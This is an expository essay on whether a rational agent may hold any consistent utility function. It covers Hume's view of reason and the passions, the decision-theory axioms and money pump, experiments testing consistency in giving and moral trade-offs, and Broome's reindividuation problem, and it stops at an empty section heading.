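# Whether a rational agent may have any utility function, and the moral-realist objection

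## What does it mean to say that reason allows any preference?

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose among options, especially when their results are uncertain. Philosophers, economists and statisticians all work on it. The standard version starts from what a person already prefers, sets conditions on how those preferences must fit together, and uses them to determine which option the person should take. It does not specify which things are worth preferring. Many people who use the theory conclude that a rational person may want anything at all, so long as their wants are consistent. They usually trace this view to the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), and its defenders are called Humeans. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants or believes, and many of them oppose the Humeans because they think some preferences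 are mistaken even when they are consistent with the person's other preferences.

One case illustrates most of the dispute. A person, the callous agent, faces three possible outcomes: nobody is harmed, the agent gets a bruise that fades in a week, or a stranger dies. The agent ranks "nobody is harmed" first, the stranger's death second, and the bruise last. If the only way to avoid the bruise is to let the stranger die, the agent lets the stranger die. The agent understands what death is, has no grudge against the stranger, and takes no pleasure in killing, since the agent would rather nobody got hurt. The agent cares less about the stranger's life than about avoiding the bruise. All the agent's other preferences are fully consistent with one another.

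In this debate, a preference is a judgement or disposition that ranks one outcome or option above another. It need not involve any feeling, since someone can prefer going to the dentist to having a toothache without liking the dentist. An outcome is a possible result of a choice, described in every respect that matters to the person choosing. If the callous agent cared whether the stranger was a child, "a stranger dies" would have to count as two outcomes. A utility function represents a person's preferences by assigning numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes the person prefers.

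An agent's utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers, whatever the reason for the preference. The word "utility" can mislead because the classical utilitarians used it for happiness, but here it means neither happiness nor self-interest. If a mother would rather drown than have her child drown, her utility function gives a higher number to the outcome in which she dies, even though she won't enjoy that outcome and it doesn't serve her interests in any ordinary sense. So asking whether a rational agent may have any utility function means asking whether reason permits every consistent set of preferences, including generous and spiteful ones.

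### Hume's passage

The classic text is a paragraph in Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), in the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*. Hume writes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...", to choose his own total ruin to spare a person "wholly unknown to me" the least uneasiness, or to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater".

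The callous agent's preference is a smaller-scale version of Hume's scratched finger example. Hume's example of total ruin shows that he is not defending selfishness, as readers who remember only the finger may think. In it, someone gives up everything to save a stranger a moment's discomfort, which is close to the opposite of the callous agent's preference. In the example of the lesser good, someone is knowingly imprudent. "Good" cannot mean "whatever I prefer" there, or the example would contradict itself. The economist Robert Sugden (2020), in *Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences*, points out that Hume elsewhere defines good and evil as pleasure and pain, so the example describes a person who knowingly prefers the less pleasant thing. On this view, preferences need not be selfish, altruistic or prudent to be consistent with reason.

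Hume thinks reasoning is either comparing ideas, as in mathematics, or working out what causes what. Either way it ends in a judgement, which is true if it agrees with the thing it represents and false if it doesn't. A passion (his word for desires and emotions of every kind) represents nothing. When he is angry, Hume says, his anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. A passion therefore cannot be false, so reason cannot contradict it.

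His second argument is about motivation. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market; the arithmetic alone would never move him to act. Only an impulse can oppose an impulse, and reason by itself supplies none. He therefore concludes that reason is, and ought only to be, "the slave of the passions".

Hume's comparison of a passion with being five feet tall is the weak spot. Adrian Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, objects that people hope for things, fear things and despair of things. Without the object, nobody could tell from a knotted stomach and a racing heart whether they felt fear or grief. Even Hume's own examples need an object, since nobody can prefer the destruction of the world without some idea of it. Yet Piper does not conclude that it is irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. She argues that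 a desire is irrational because of its object only if that object contradicts itself, as when someone wants to be fashionably thin and also to eat Black Forest torte on demand, whereas the destruction of the world is at least possible. This seems right as far as it goes, since a wish for rain involves a thought of rain, but a dry day does not make the wish false.

The argument leaves open whether falsehood is the only fault that reason can find. Hume builds that assumption into his definition of reason. In a later section of the *Treatise*, "Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason", he describes reason as "the discovery of truth or falshood", and the rest follows quickly from that definition. An opponent can reject the definition and hold that a reasonable person also responds to what is worth wanting. Or the opponent can accept it and add that there are truths about what is worth wanting,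 which reason might discover like any others. Neither reply requires the claim that a desire is itself true or false.

Hume accepts that people may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. For example, someone who longs for a piece of fruit because he thinks it delicious will stop longing for it once convinced that it is not. Suppose the callous agent dreaded the bruise as the first sign of a fatal clot, or mistook the stranger for a waxwork. Learning the truth might then change the preference, and a Humean can recommend the truth as readily as anyone. Many ugly preferences in real life no doubt depend on such errors. But Hume insists that even in these cases the judgement, strictly speaking, is unreasonable and not the passion. The exception also does not apply to the callous agent,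 who has the facts right.

### Extreme and moderate Humeans

Modern Humeans disagree about whether a combination of preferences can be irrational when each preference is rationally permissible on its own. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) gives the two camps their standard names. Extreme Humeans hold that no preference, and no set of preferences, is irrational. Moderate Humeans agree about single preferences but hold that certain combinations are irrational.

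According to Broome, moderates accept two kinds of limit on preferences. The first ties preferences about means to preferences about ends. Suppose the callous agent must go through one of two doors and doesn't care about the doors themselves. If the agent takes the left-hand door, nobody is harmed, and if the agent takes the right-hand door, the stranger dies. Since the agent prefers that nobody is harmed, it would be irrational to prefer the right-hand door. The second limit is consistency, and the best-known example is transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C not prefer C to A. The callous agent prefers "nobody comes to harm" to the death, and the death to the bruise, so the agent must not prefer the bruise to "nobody comes to harm". The axioms of decision theory are conditions of this kind.

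So the claim that reason permits any *consistent* utility function is the moderate's. Moderates accept its odd consequence that the callous agent is rational while a kind person with muddled preferences is not. Broome argues that this middle position is much harder to maintain than it looks.

Hume may have belonged to neither camp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports "heated debate" over what he meant by his main theses about reason and passion. Broome credits him with the limit on means and ends. Sugden (2006), in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory*, denies even this and argues that Hume did not apply the idea of rationality to actions at all. The text supports Sugden well. In the later section of the *Treatise*, Hume says that calling an action unreasonable because of the false belief behind it is a "figurative and improper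 way of speaking". He adds that passions, volitions and actions are complete in themselves, "implying no reference to other passions, volitions, and actions". If so, two desires can move a person toward incompatible actions but cannot contradict each other, and it is hard to see what a consistency axiom would be a requirement of.

The extreme Humean judges every preference by reason and finds it permissible. Sugden reads Hume as making no such judgment, because a desire, like a person's height, cannot be either reasonable or unreasonable. Hume writes that where no false belief is involved, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" a passion. The phrase "reason allows it" conveys only that the passion is not condemned, and leaves out that it is not justified either.

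Sugden also searches Hume's psychology for some other standard by which a preference could count as an error, and finds none. In one of his cases, a man drinks a little more than doctors advise. After another regular at his pub dies of liver disease, he drinks less for a while, then returns to his old habits as the memory fades. He learns no medical statistics at any point. Sugden thinks there may be no answer to the question of which level of drinking came from a false belief, since the change was in how vividly the man felt the danger. Pleasure cannot be the standard either, because Hume thinks that some desires, such as hunger, do not arise from the prospect of pleasure, and that the pleasures of music and of wine have little in common beyond the name.

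The philosopher Christine Korsgaard raises a related objection in a passage that Sinhababu quotes in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*. She complains that Hume identifies a person's end with what the person wants most, and seems to infer what the person wants most from what the person does. Nobody could then fail to pursue their ends, so a rule telling people to pursue them could not be broken and would hardly be a rule. Kong (2013), in *Hume and practical reason*, lists Korsgaard among those who read Hume as a sceptic about reason's power to guide action, and argues that he was not one.

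Other interpreters go further and find in Hume an account of which ends are rational. They start from what he calls calm passions, such as benevolence and the love of life. These move people without much inner disturbance, and he says people easily mistake them for reason. The interpreters add his remark that we correct for our own position by taking "steady and general" points of view, as we allow for distance when judging the beauty of a face. From such a viewpoint the stranger's death would surely look worse than the bruise. Hume even writes in one place that reason requires impartial conduct.

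Piper develops this reading in detail in order to reject it. Hume himself explains the "reason" that requires impartiality as a calm and general determination of the passions. Calmness does not guarantee impartiality, since plenty of people are both calm and biased, and the callous agent could well be one of them. Piper adds that following regular laws does not make the passions rational, since litmus paper also reacts regularly to acid and nobody calls its colour rational. She concludes that we must take Hume at his word, and she regards this as a problem for his view, which then gives no grounds for criticising a man whose one aim in life is to count blades of grass.

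### Three complaints about one preference

Most people who consider the callous agent feel that something has gone badly wrong, and they criticize the agent with the first word that comes to mind, even though the words they might choose do not all mean the same thing.

In the sense that matters most for decision theory, calling the preference *irrational* means that the agent's attitudes don't fit together. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has just overcooked the eggs. We can tell that her beliefs conflict without knowing anything about her cooking. Some philosophers use "irrational" more broadly, for any failure to respond to good reasons, and much of the dispute over Humean views comes from people switching between the two uses.

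The claim that the preference goes *against the reasons there are* is about normative reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or attitude, whether or not it moves the person. If the bridge ahead has collapsed, a walker has a reason to take the other path, even if she hasn't heard about the collapse and her plans are coherent. The man who counts blades of grass may be in a similar position. His preferences are coherent and he harms nobody, but one might think he has far better reasons to do almost anything else.

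Calling the preference *morally wrong* is a third complaint, which Hume distinguished from calling it unreasonable. He writes that actions can be laudable or blameable but not reasonable or unreasonable, so the two pairs of words cannot mean the same thing. Someone who mistakes a nasty fruit for a pleasant one has made an error, but deserves pity rather than blame. Hume thought moral distinctions come from feelings of approval and disapproval, so he can still find the callous agent detestable. He was arguing against rationalists such as Samuel Clarke. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, Clarke held that preserving an innocent person's life is "fit and reasonable in itself" and that taking a life without justification is unreasonable. So for Clarke, showing that the callous agent is wicked also shows that the agent is unreasonable.

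A moral realist need not agree with Clarke. A realist holds that the callous agent's preference can be wrong whatever anyone wants, and most realists would add that the stranger's death gives the agent a reason to put up with the bruise. But concluding that the preference is irrational takes a further argument, which a realist can decline to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* explains that if practical rationality consists only in taking the means to one's ends, then refusing to act morally is not irrational when acting morally would not serve one's ends. That conclusion alarms people who want morality to bind every rational being, but it does not make the refusal any less wrong.

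The separation also works in the other direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* explains that the philosopher Stephen Darwall treats the demand to take the means to one's ends as a demand for coherence only, from which nothing follows about what a person has reason to do. He says the same of the principles of decision theory that tell people to maximise utility given their preferences. If he is right, proving that the callous agent satisfies every axiom answers the charge of incoherence but not the other two charges.

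## What do the axioms of decision theory rule out?

To show that the callous agent is coherent, we must first state what coherence requires. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern did this in 1944 with four conditions, or axioms, on preferences among lotteries. A lottery is an option that yields each of its possible outcomes with a stated probability. For example, a lottery might carry a 10% chance of a bruise and a 90% chance that nobody gets hurt. A certain bruise also counts as a lottery, with only one possible outcome.

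### The four axioms

Completeness requires a person to rank any two options, either one above the other or both equally. Someone who cannot rank "two more people learn to read" against "two more people reach the age of sixty" violates it.

Transitivity rules out preferences that run in a circle, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. It applies to ties as well as strict preferences.

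Under continuity, a person who ranks three options as worst, middling and best must find some lottery between the worst and the best exactly as good as getting the middling one for certain. For example, someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, must find some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok.

Independence requires that an agent's ranking of two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. Someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer an even chance of tea or water to an even chance of coffee or water.

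People have doubted every one of these axioms. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, recalls Jean-Paul Sartre's young man who must either care for his sick mother or join the French Resistance. Even after long thought, he may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good, and it seems harsh to call him irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists therefore require only that a person *could* fill the gaps in their preferences without breaking the other axioms. Several different utility functions may then fit the same person. The callous agent has no such gaps, so this hardly affects the present question.

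The French economist Maurice Allais devised a counterexample to independence. One of a hundred numbered tickets will be drawn at random. In the first choice, a person can have 2,400 dollars for certain, or a gamble that pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets, 2,400 dollars on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure money. In the second choice, the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, which leaves 2,400 dollars on 34 tickets against 2,500 dollars on 33. Many of the same people then choose the larger prize. But in each choice the 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so by independence they should not affect which option a person prefers. No utility function fits both answers, because the first requires 0.34 × u(2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.01 × u(0), where u stands for utility, and the second requires the reverse. Unless one redescribes the outcomes, so that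 winning nothing after turning down a sure thing counts as a different outcome from simply winning nothing, these people violate an axiom without seeming foolish.

### The theorem

The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a real number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem.

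The numbers come from the traveller's attitude to risk. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and the traveller finds Bangkok exactly as good as a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 0.75. On a scale where Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is again three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

The theorem makes the utility function unique up to positive linear transformation. Multiplying all the numbers by the same positive constant and adding another constant keeps them faithful to the preferences, and no other change does. The zero and the unit are therefore as arbitrary as those of a thermometer, and it is meaningless to call one outcome "twice as good" as another because its number is twice as large. The relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes do stay fixed. Two people's scales also have no common zero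 or unit. If two travellers both put Bangkok at 0.75, one may be delighted to go to Cardiff while the other sees it as merely the least bad option.

### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is that anyone who violates it will agree, step by step, to a sure loss. Suppose a traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff, and starts with a ticket to Amsterdam.

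1. A dealer offers a Bangkok ticket in exchange for the Amsterdam one. The traveller prefers Bangkok and accepts.
2. The dealer offers a Cardiff ticket for the Bangkok one. The traveller prefers Cardiff and accepts.
3. The dealer offers the original Amsterdam ticket for the Cardiff one plus a small fee. The traveller prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff, so some fee must be small enough to be worth paying, and the traveller pays it.

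The traveller now holds the ticket they began with and has less money. The dealer can start again, which is why people call the victim a money pump.

As a forecast this is weak, because a traveller who foresees the whole sequence can refuse the first swap, and few people meet such dealers. Buchak's *Decision Theory*, a handbook chapter with the same title as Thoma's, explains that philosophers usually take the pump to reveal an internal defect rather than a practical danger. On this reading, the defect exists even if the traveller never meets a dealer, because the traveller welcomes the three trades one at a time but would reject them as a package, and so values the same thing differently depending on how someone describes it.

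Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, still resist transitivity, arguing that different features may matter in different comparisons. A buyer might compare the first car with the second on speed, the second with the third on safety, and the first with the third on beauty, so there is no reason to expect the three preferences to be transitive. Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means, so anyone whose preferences are judgements about which option is better is committed to it. This reply works if preferences are such judgements, but it has less force for a Humean who thinks of them as bare dispositions to choose. That Humean will have to defend transitivity with the money-pump argument instead.

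The money pump does not depend on where the tickets lead. If the three tickets led to a bruise, a death and a quiet afternoon, a person with circular preferences would still lose money in the same three steps, while a person who ranked the outcomes without a cycle would be safe, whatever the order.

### Any assignment of numbers will do

The Humean needs the direction of the theorem that says preferences that follow any assignment of numbers satisfy the axioms. Textbooks tend to focus on the converse because it is more surprising and harder to prove. The proof the Humean needs is short enough to give in full.

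For any assignment of real numbers to a finite set of outcomes, we can imagine an agent that ranks each lottery L by its expected utility, EU(L), and is indifferent between lotteries with equal expected utility.

Completeness holds because, of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Transitivity holds because "at least as large as" is transitive among numbers.

The other two axioms concern mixtures of lotteries. A mixture that gives A with probability p and C otherwise has expected utility p × EU(A) + (1 − p) × EU(C), which follows from multiplying out the probabilities.

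For continuity, suppose the agent ranks A lowest, B in the middle and C highest. If EU(A) and EU(C) are equal, all three are equal and any mixture will do. Otherwise set

p = (EU(C) − EU(B)) / (EU(C) − EU(A)).

Since EU(B) lies between EU(A) and EU(C), p lies between 0 and 1. Substituting this p into the formula for mixtures gives EU(B), so the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

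Ranking options by expected utility satisfies independence. Suppose A and B are each mixed with C, and A and B have the same probability p > 0 in their mixtures. The terms for C cancel, so the expected utilities of the two mixtures differ by p × (EU(A) − EU(B)). That difference is positive, negative or zero exactly when EU(A) − EU(B) is, so mixing never changes the ranking.

All four axioms hold, and the proof never used any information about what the outcomes were. The dealer also cannot exploit such an agent. The agent accepts only swaps that keep the expected utility of their holdings the same or raise it. If the agent cares about money at all, holding the original ticket with less money has lower expected utility than their starting position, so no series of acceptable swaps can lead there.

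Now apply this to two people who face the same three outcomes.

| Outcome | Callous agent | Considerate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is hurt | 1 | 1 |
| The agent gets a bruise | 0 | 0.999999 |
| A stranger dies | 0.9 | 0 |

Suppose the callous agent must choose between the stranger's certain death and a gamble with probability q of a bruise and nobody hurt otherwise. The death has utility 0.9 and the gamble has expected utility 1 − q. The agent therefore prefers the death if q is greater than 10%, is indifferent if q is exactly 10%, and will risk the bruise to keep the stranger alive if q is lower. So even this agent gives the stranger's life some weight. Compared with nobody being hurt, the death lowers the agent's utility by a tenth as much as the bruise does.

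Suppose the considerate agent must choose between a guaranteed bruise and a gamble with probability r of the stranger's death and no harm otherwise. The bruise has utility 0.999999 and the gamble has expected utility 1 − r, so the agent takes the bruise whenever the risk of death is above one in a million. But this agent has a threshold too, and would accept a one-in-ten-million risk of the stranger's death to avoid the bruise.

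The dealer can't exploit either agent. Starting from the outcome each ranks worst, the callous agent will trade the bruise for the death and then the death for "nobody is hurt", while the considerate agent will trade the death for the bruise and then the bruise for "nobody is hurt". Both stop there, and no offer will bring them back to where they started. Both satisfy the four axioms, as would an agent with any other three numbers in the table.

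### A prohibition without exceptions

The axioms exclude more than muddled preferences. A person might prefer that nobody be hurt, regard a stranger's death as the worst outcome, and accept a bruise rather than run any risk of that death, however small. These preferences violate continuity, though many people would call them saintly, or at least principled, and some moral traditions teach something like them.

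Continuity requires some probability of death at which the gamble between the death and "nobody is hurt" is exactly as good as the bruise. No such probability exists for this person, who prefers "nobody is hurt" to the bruise but prefers the bruise to a gamble with any risk of death. If "nobody is hurt" has a utility of 1 and the death has a utility of 0, the bruise must have a utility higher than 1 − r for every risk r above zero. That requires a utility of at least 1, but then the bruise would rank at least as high as "nobody is hurt."

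Continuity excludes giving infinite priority to anything, whether a stranger's life or the agent's own comfort. It therefore also rules out an absolute egoist who would rather a stranger died for certain than run any risk of a bruise. The result is still odd for a moral realist, because the callous agent with a threshold of 10% satisfies the axiom, as would one with a threshold of one in a billion, while a person who refuses on principle to gamble with someone else's life violates it.

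One response is that hardly anyone has such preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* describes someone who insists that no probability of dying would be small enough to accept for the sake of ten dollars. The same person would presumably cross the road to pick up a ten-dollar note, despite a tiny risk of being killed by a car. People also accept small risks to strangers, as when someone with a bruise drives to the chemist for a cold pack and slightly endangers pedestrians. This is good evidence about how people live, but it does not show that a person who refused to drive would be irrational. The driver might also decide, on reflection, that the drive was a lapse and not what they prefer.

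Another response is to drop continuity and keep the other three axioms. The scrupulous person could compare any two lotteries first by the probability of death, preferring the lower, and use the probability of a bruise only to break ties. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery preserves both ties and which one had the lower probability of death. So a person can refuse all exceptions and still be immune to the money pump. But exact ties in the risk of death are rare, because almost anything a person does slightly alters somebody's chance of dying. A person who followed the rule strictly would therefore almost never consider bruises, or any of the things that make life worth living.

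Someone could instead keep a single utility for each outcome but not require it to be a real number. Some number systems contain infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Let ε be an infinitesimal, and assign "nobody is hurt" 1, the bruise 1 − ε and the death 0. For any ordinary risk r, the gamble's expected utility is 1 − r, which is below 1 − ε, so the person always takes the bruise. This is the same ranking as before in a different notation. A lottery's expected utility is now 1 minus the probability of death minus ε times the probability of a bruise, and the last term matters only when two lotteries have the same probability of death, so lesser concerns are still swamped.

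Continuity may not be a requirement of reason. The other three axioms look like conditions on how judgements fit together, while continuity looks more like a condition for measuring preferences on one real-valued scale. A similar axiom serves this purpose in the statistician Leonard Savage's later system, which derives a person's probabilities as well as utilities from preferences, and the Stanford entry classes it among the "structural" axioms. If continuity is only a convenience, a moderate Humean should give it up and permit even more than the slogan about utility functions suggests. If it is a real requirement, reason permits any utility function, but some preferences, including ones that many people admire, correspond to none.

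### What the numbers stand for

Decision theorists also disagree about what the 0.9 in the callous agent's column measures. Thoma calls the two main positions constructivism and realism. For a constructivist, a utility function is a convenient summary of preferences. The 0.9 means that the agent switches at a 10% risk of a bruise, and it measures nothing further. A person with circular preferences has no utility function, so it makes no sense to tell that person to maximise it. On this view, the instruction to maximise expected utility can only mean "have preferences that satisfy the axioms".

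For a realist, utility is a psychological quantity that exists whether or not the person's preferences are in order. Modern realists mostly take it to be the strength of a desire, or the degree to which the person gets what they want, rather than pleasure. On this reading the callous agent's aversion to the death really is a tenth as strong as the aversion to the bruise. (Realism about utility is not moral realism. One can hold that desires have measurable strengths and also that no moral claim is true.)

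Buchak objects that this division combines two issues: whether utilities are defined by preferences or only discovered from them, and whether utilities correspond to anything in the mind. A functionalist, for example, can hold that utility is psychologically real but partly constituted by its role in preference.

How much the axioms cover depends on the reading. Someone's desire for the stranger to live might be far stronger than their desire to avoid the bruise, even though their preferences among lotteries match the callous agent's column exactly and satisfy every axiom. A realist who thinks desires can differ from preferences in this way can still find a fault, because the person maximises the expectation of *some* utility function but not of the one that measures their own desires. A strict constructivist cannot recognise such a fault. So even the modest demand that people pursue what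 they want most may go beyond consistency. The Stanford entry raises the same puzzle when it remarks that a person can be consistent in many ways, and surely not all of them serve the person's true ends.

The theorem does not justify anyone's preferences on either reading, because the utilities it yields only describe those preferences. The callous agent's preference for the death over the bruise is part of what gives the death a utility of 0.9, so citing that number as a reason for the preference would be circular. The theorem does not justify the axioms either. It shows only what follows for anyone who satisfies them, and separate arguments, such as the money pump, are needed to show that anyone should. Thoma adds that even a person who satisfies all the axioms may fit some other description equally well, so the theorem alone cannot establish that the utilities are what the person has in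 mind.

Buchak compares the axioms with logic. A person's beliefs can be consistent with one another and still be unreasonable given the evidence. For example, someone could believe that the moon is an egg and adjust every other belief to fit. If the axioms constrain preferences as logic constrains beliefs, preferences could satisfy the axioms and still be unreasonable.

A Humean will reply that the comparison assumes what it needs to prove, since on Hume's view a passion, unlike a belief, cannot be false. That may be right, but the reply depends on Hume's argument about the passions, and the theorem adds no support for that argument.

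### Consistency in the laboratory

The proof that generous and callous people can both be consistent concerns imaginary agents. Economists and psychologists have used the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to test whether actual people are consistent when they decide how much to give away or whom to save. A person who picks A when B was also available reveals that they rank A at least as high as B. Choices can also reveal this ranking through a chain, as when someone picks A over C and C over B. GARP forbids a person who has revealed this ranking, directly or through a chain, from picking B when they could have had A with something left over.

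Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, recruited 176 volunteers from economics courses and asked them to divide tokens with an anonymous stranger, at an exchange rate that changed from one decision to the next. In one decision, each of 60 tokens was worth one point if the subject kept it and two if the subject passed it on, and each point was worth ten cents. Most subjects made eight such decisions and the last group made eleven, and the experimenters paid out one of them, picked at random. When each cent a subject gave up was worth one cent to the other person, subjects gave away about 23% on average.

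Only 18 of the 176 failed any of three versions of the revealed preference test, and only three of those 18 were seriously inconsistent by the researchers' threshold. The test was hard to pass by chance. In a simulation of people choosing at random, 78% committed violations over eight decisions and 95% over eleven.

The consistent subjects wanted very different things. Forty kept every token every time, twenty-five always made the two payoffs equal, and eleven gave the tokens to whichever person would get more from them. In the last group, which had 34 subjects, the researchers also tested for spite by fixing how many tokens each person held and letting the subject choose what a token was worth, from nothing to ten cents. A subject with 10 tokens facing a stranger with 130 could take $1 and let the stranger have $13, or could cut the value to six cents, leaving 60 cents for the subject and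 $7.80 for the stranger. Eight subjects gave up their own money in this way at least once. A single well-behaved set of preferences could explain the choices of four of them, but not those of the other four. These numbers are too small to conclude that spite makes people less consistent, but at least some spiteful people are perfectly consistent.

Andreoni and Miller conclude that altruism is rational, and they explicitly mean that altruistic choices fit a well-behaved utility function. Economists commonly define rationality this way. By that definition, keeping all the money is also rational, and so is paying to make a stranger poorer.

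For *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) told 1,745 American adults about a war that one country was certain to win. It could keep fighting with conventional weapons, in which case millions of conscripted soldiers would die, or bomb the other side's civilians to force an earlier surrender, or do some of each. In one version, six million soldiers would die without any bombing and almost none if four million civilians died. Subjects chose the combination of deaths that felt morally right to them. They judged 21 versions with different numbers, in which each dead civilian saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers, and then the same 21 versions with the story changed so that either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

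Most subjects (71%) compromised at least some of the time, killing some civilians to save some soldiers. A person could violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) up to 152 times in one set of 21 answers. The median for the real subjects was zero, compared with 61 for random answers and 45 for simulated people who responded to the numbers as the subjects did on average but had no underlying ranking. With the original story, 71% of all subjects and 59% of those who had compromised committed no violations. On a scale where 0.5 treats civilians and soldiers alike, an average subject gave civilians a weight of about 0.5 when the civilians had supported the war and 0.8 when the soldiers had volunteered.

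Guzmán and colleagues take these results as evidence that an unconscious mental system weighs moral values against each other. They also take them as evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory, on which the thought of killing innocents sets off an alarm that cannot be weighed against anything. Greene objected that his theory does not deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that he missed their main point, which was that people compromise *consistently*, and that no version of his theory explains this. Both sides could accept the count of violations, because they disagree about the mental processes behind people's judgments.

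The count shows that people with opposed moral views can each be consistent, which the proof had already shown to be possible. But anyone who gives the same extreme answer every time passes automatically. In the war experiment, 367 people did this in all 42 cases, some sparing every civilian and others sacrificing every civilian. Guzmán and colleagues also mention an earlier study that could not use economists for comparison because many of them chose the same extreme option every time to avoid the embarrassment of a violation.

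The two experiments provide little evidence about continuity or independence, because the subjects compared certain outcomes rather than gambles. Someone who always spares the civilians passes GARP whether or not they would also refuse a one-in-a-billion risk to a civilian, which is the attitude continuity rules out.

The test also cannot identify what a consistent person cares about. In every version of the war, sparing all the civilians led to the most total deaths, because each civilian death would have saved more than one soldier. So a person who would never harm a bystander and a person who wanted as many people as possible to die could have given the same 21 answers without any violations.

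## Does consistency rule out anything if every preference is allowed?

A test of consistency depends on which options count as the same. In the giving experiments, the economists counted a dollar kept as the same outcome whatever the subject could have had instead. If subjects could have replied that a dollar kept in the third decision was different from a dollar kept in the fifth, nobody would have failed the test. Broome thinks that a Humean has no right to reject this reply. He argued this in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and again in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, and concluded that a moderate Humean cannot consistently condemn some combinations of preferences while condemning no single preference.

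### Splitting an outcome

Broome's example is a man called Maurice, who might stay at home, visit Rome or go mountaineering. He prefers home to Rome because cities bore him, Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and mountaineering to home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. He sees choosing Rome over the mountains as cultured rather than cowardly. These preferences run in a circle, which transitivity forbids.

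But Maurice can explain himself. He will say that "home" covers two outcomes: staying at home after turning down Rome, which he likes best of all, and staying at home after turning down the mountains, which he likes least. His ranking is then

home (Rome refused) > Rome > mountaineering > home (mountains refused),

and the circle has gone. Philosophers call this move reindividuation. It means describing the outcomes more finely until the preferences fit the axioms.

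It is sometimes clearly right to explain away circular preferences by describing the outcomes more fully. The economist Amartya Sen (1993) described a guest whose friend offers two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. When the choice is between the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one. As preferences about fruit, these are circular. But taking the big apple leaves the friend with an orange in one case and a small apple in the other, and a considerate guest cares about the difference. An outcome has to include everything that matters to the person choosing, so here it has to include what the friend eats.

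In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) gives a case in which the same move looks absurd. Herb is buying shares and wants only a high return. He picks Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat. He explains that he hates the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, and of Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, but thinks well of Fiat when the alternative is Renault. If Herb may split "Fiat" into two outcomes, he is formally as consistent as Maurice, with this ranking from best to worst: Fiat (Renault refused), Renault, Volkswagen, Fiat (Volkswagen refused).

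Anyone can do this with any circle. The recipe is to label each option with the alternative that came with it. Three options then yield six finer outcomes, and *n* options yield *n*(*n* − 1). Each finer outcome appears in exactly one possible choice. Transitivity only applies when two preferences have an outcome in common, as "A over B" and "B over C" have B, and after the relabelling no two choices have an outcome in common. It is even easy to write down a utility function that fits. Give 1 to whatever the person picks and 0 to whatever the person rejects, or a half to each if the person is indifferent. For Herb this gives:

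| Choice | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiat or Renault | Fiat (Renault refused) | Renault (Fiat refused) |
| Renault or Volkswagen | Renault (Volkswagen refused) | Volkswagen (Renault refused) |
| Volkswagen or Fiat | Volkswagen (Fiat refused) | Fiat (Volkswagen refused) |

Any assignment of numbers satisfies the axioms, so this assignment does, and the same method works for every set of choices between pairs of options. Unless something limits how options may be split, transitivity rules out no pattern of choice.

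The money pump argument does not set a limit on which preferences are allowed. A dealer could charge Maurice to swap mountaineering for Rome, then Rome for home, and then, by offering the mountains again, home for mountaineering. Broome calls this sharp practice, like stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him, because the last offer turns a pleasant stay at home into a cowardly one. Filipović objects that the dealer has no hidden knowledge and plays no trick. Whether or not the dealer acts fairly, Maurice loses money even though his preferences are not circular when the outcomes are described more finely. The proof that a consistent agent cannot be exploited this way assumed that a new offer does not change the outcome the agent already has.

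### Two remedies

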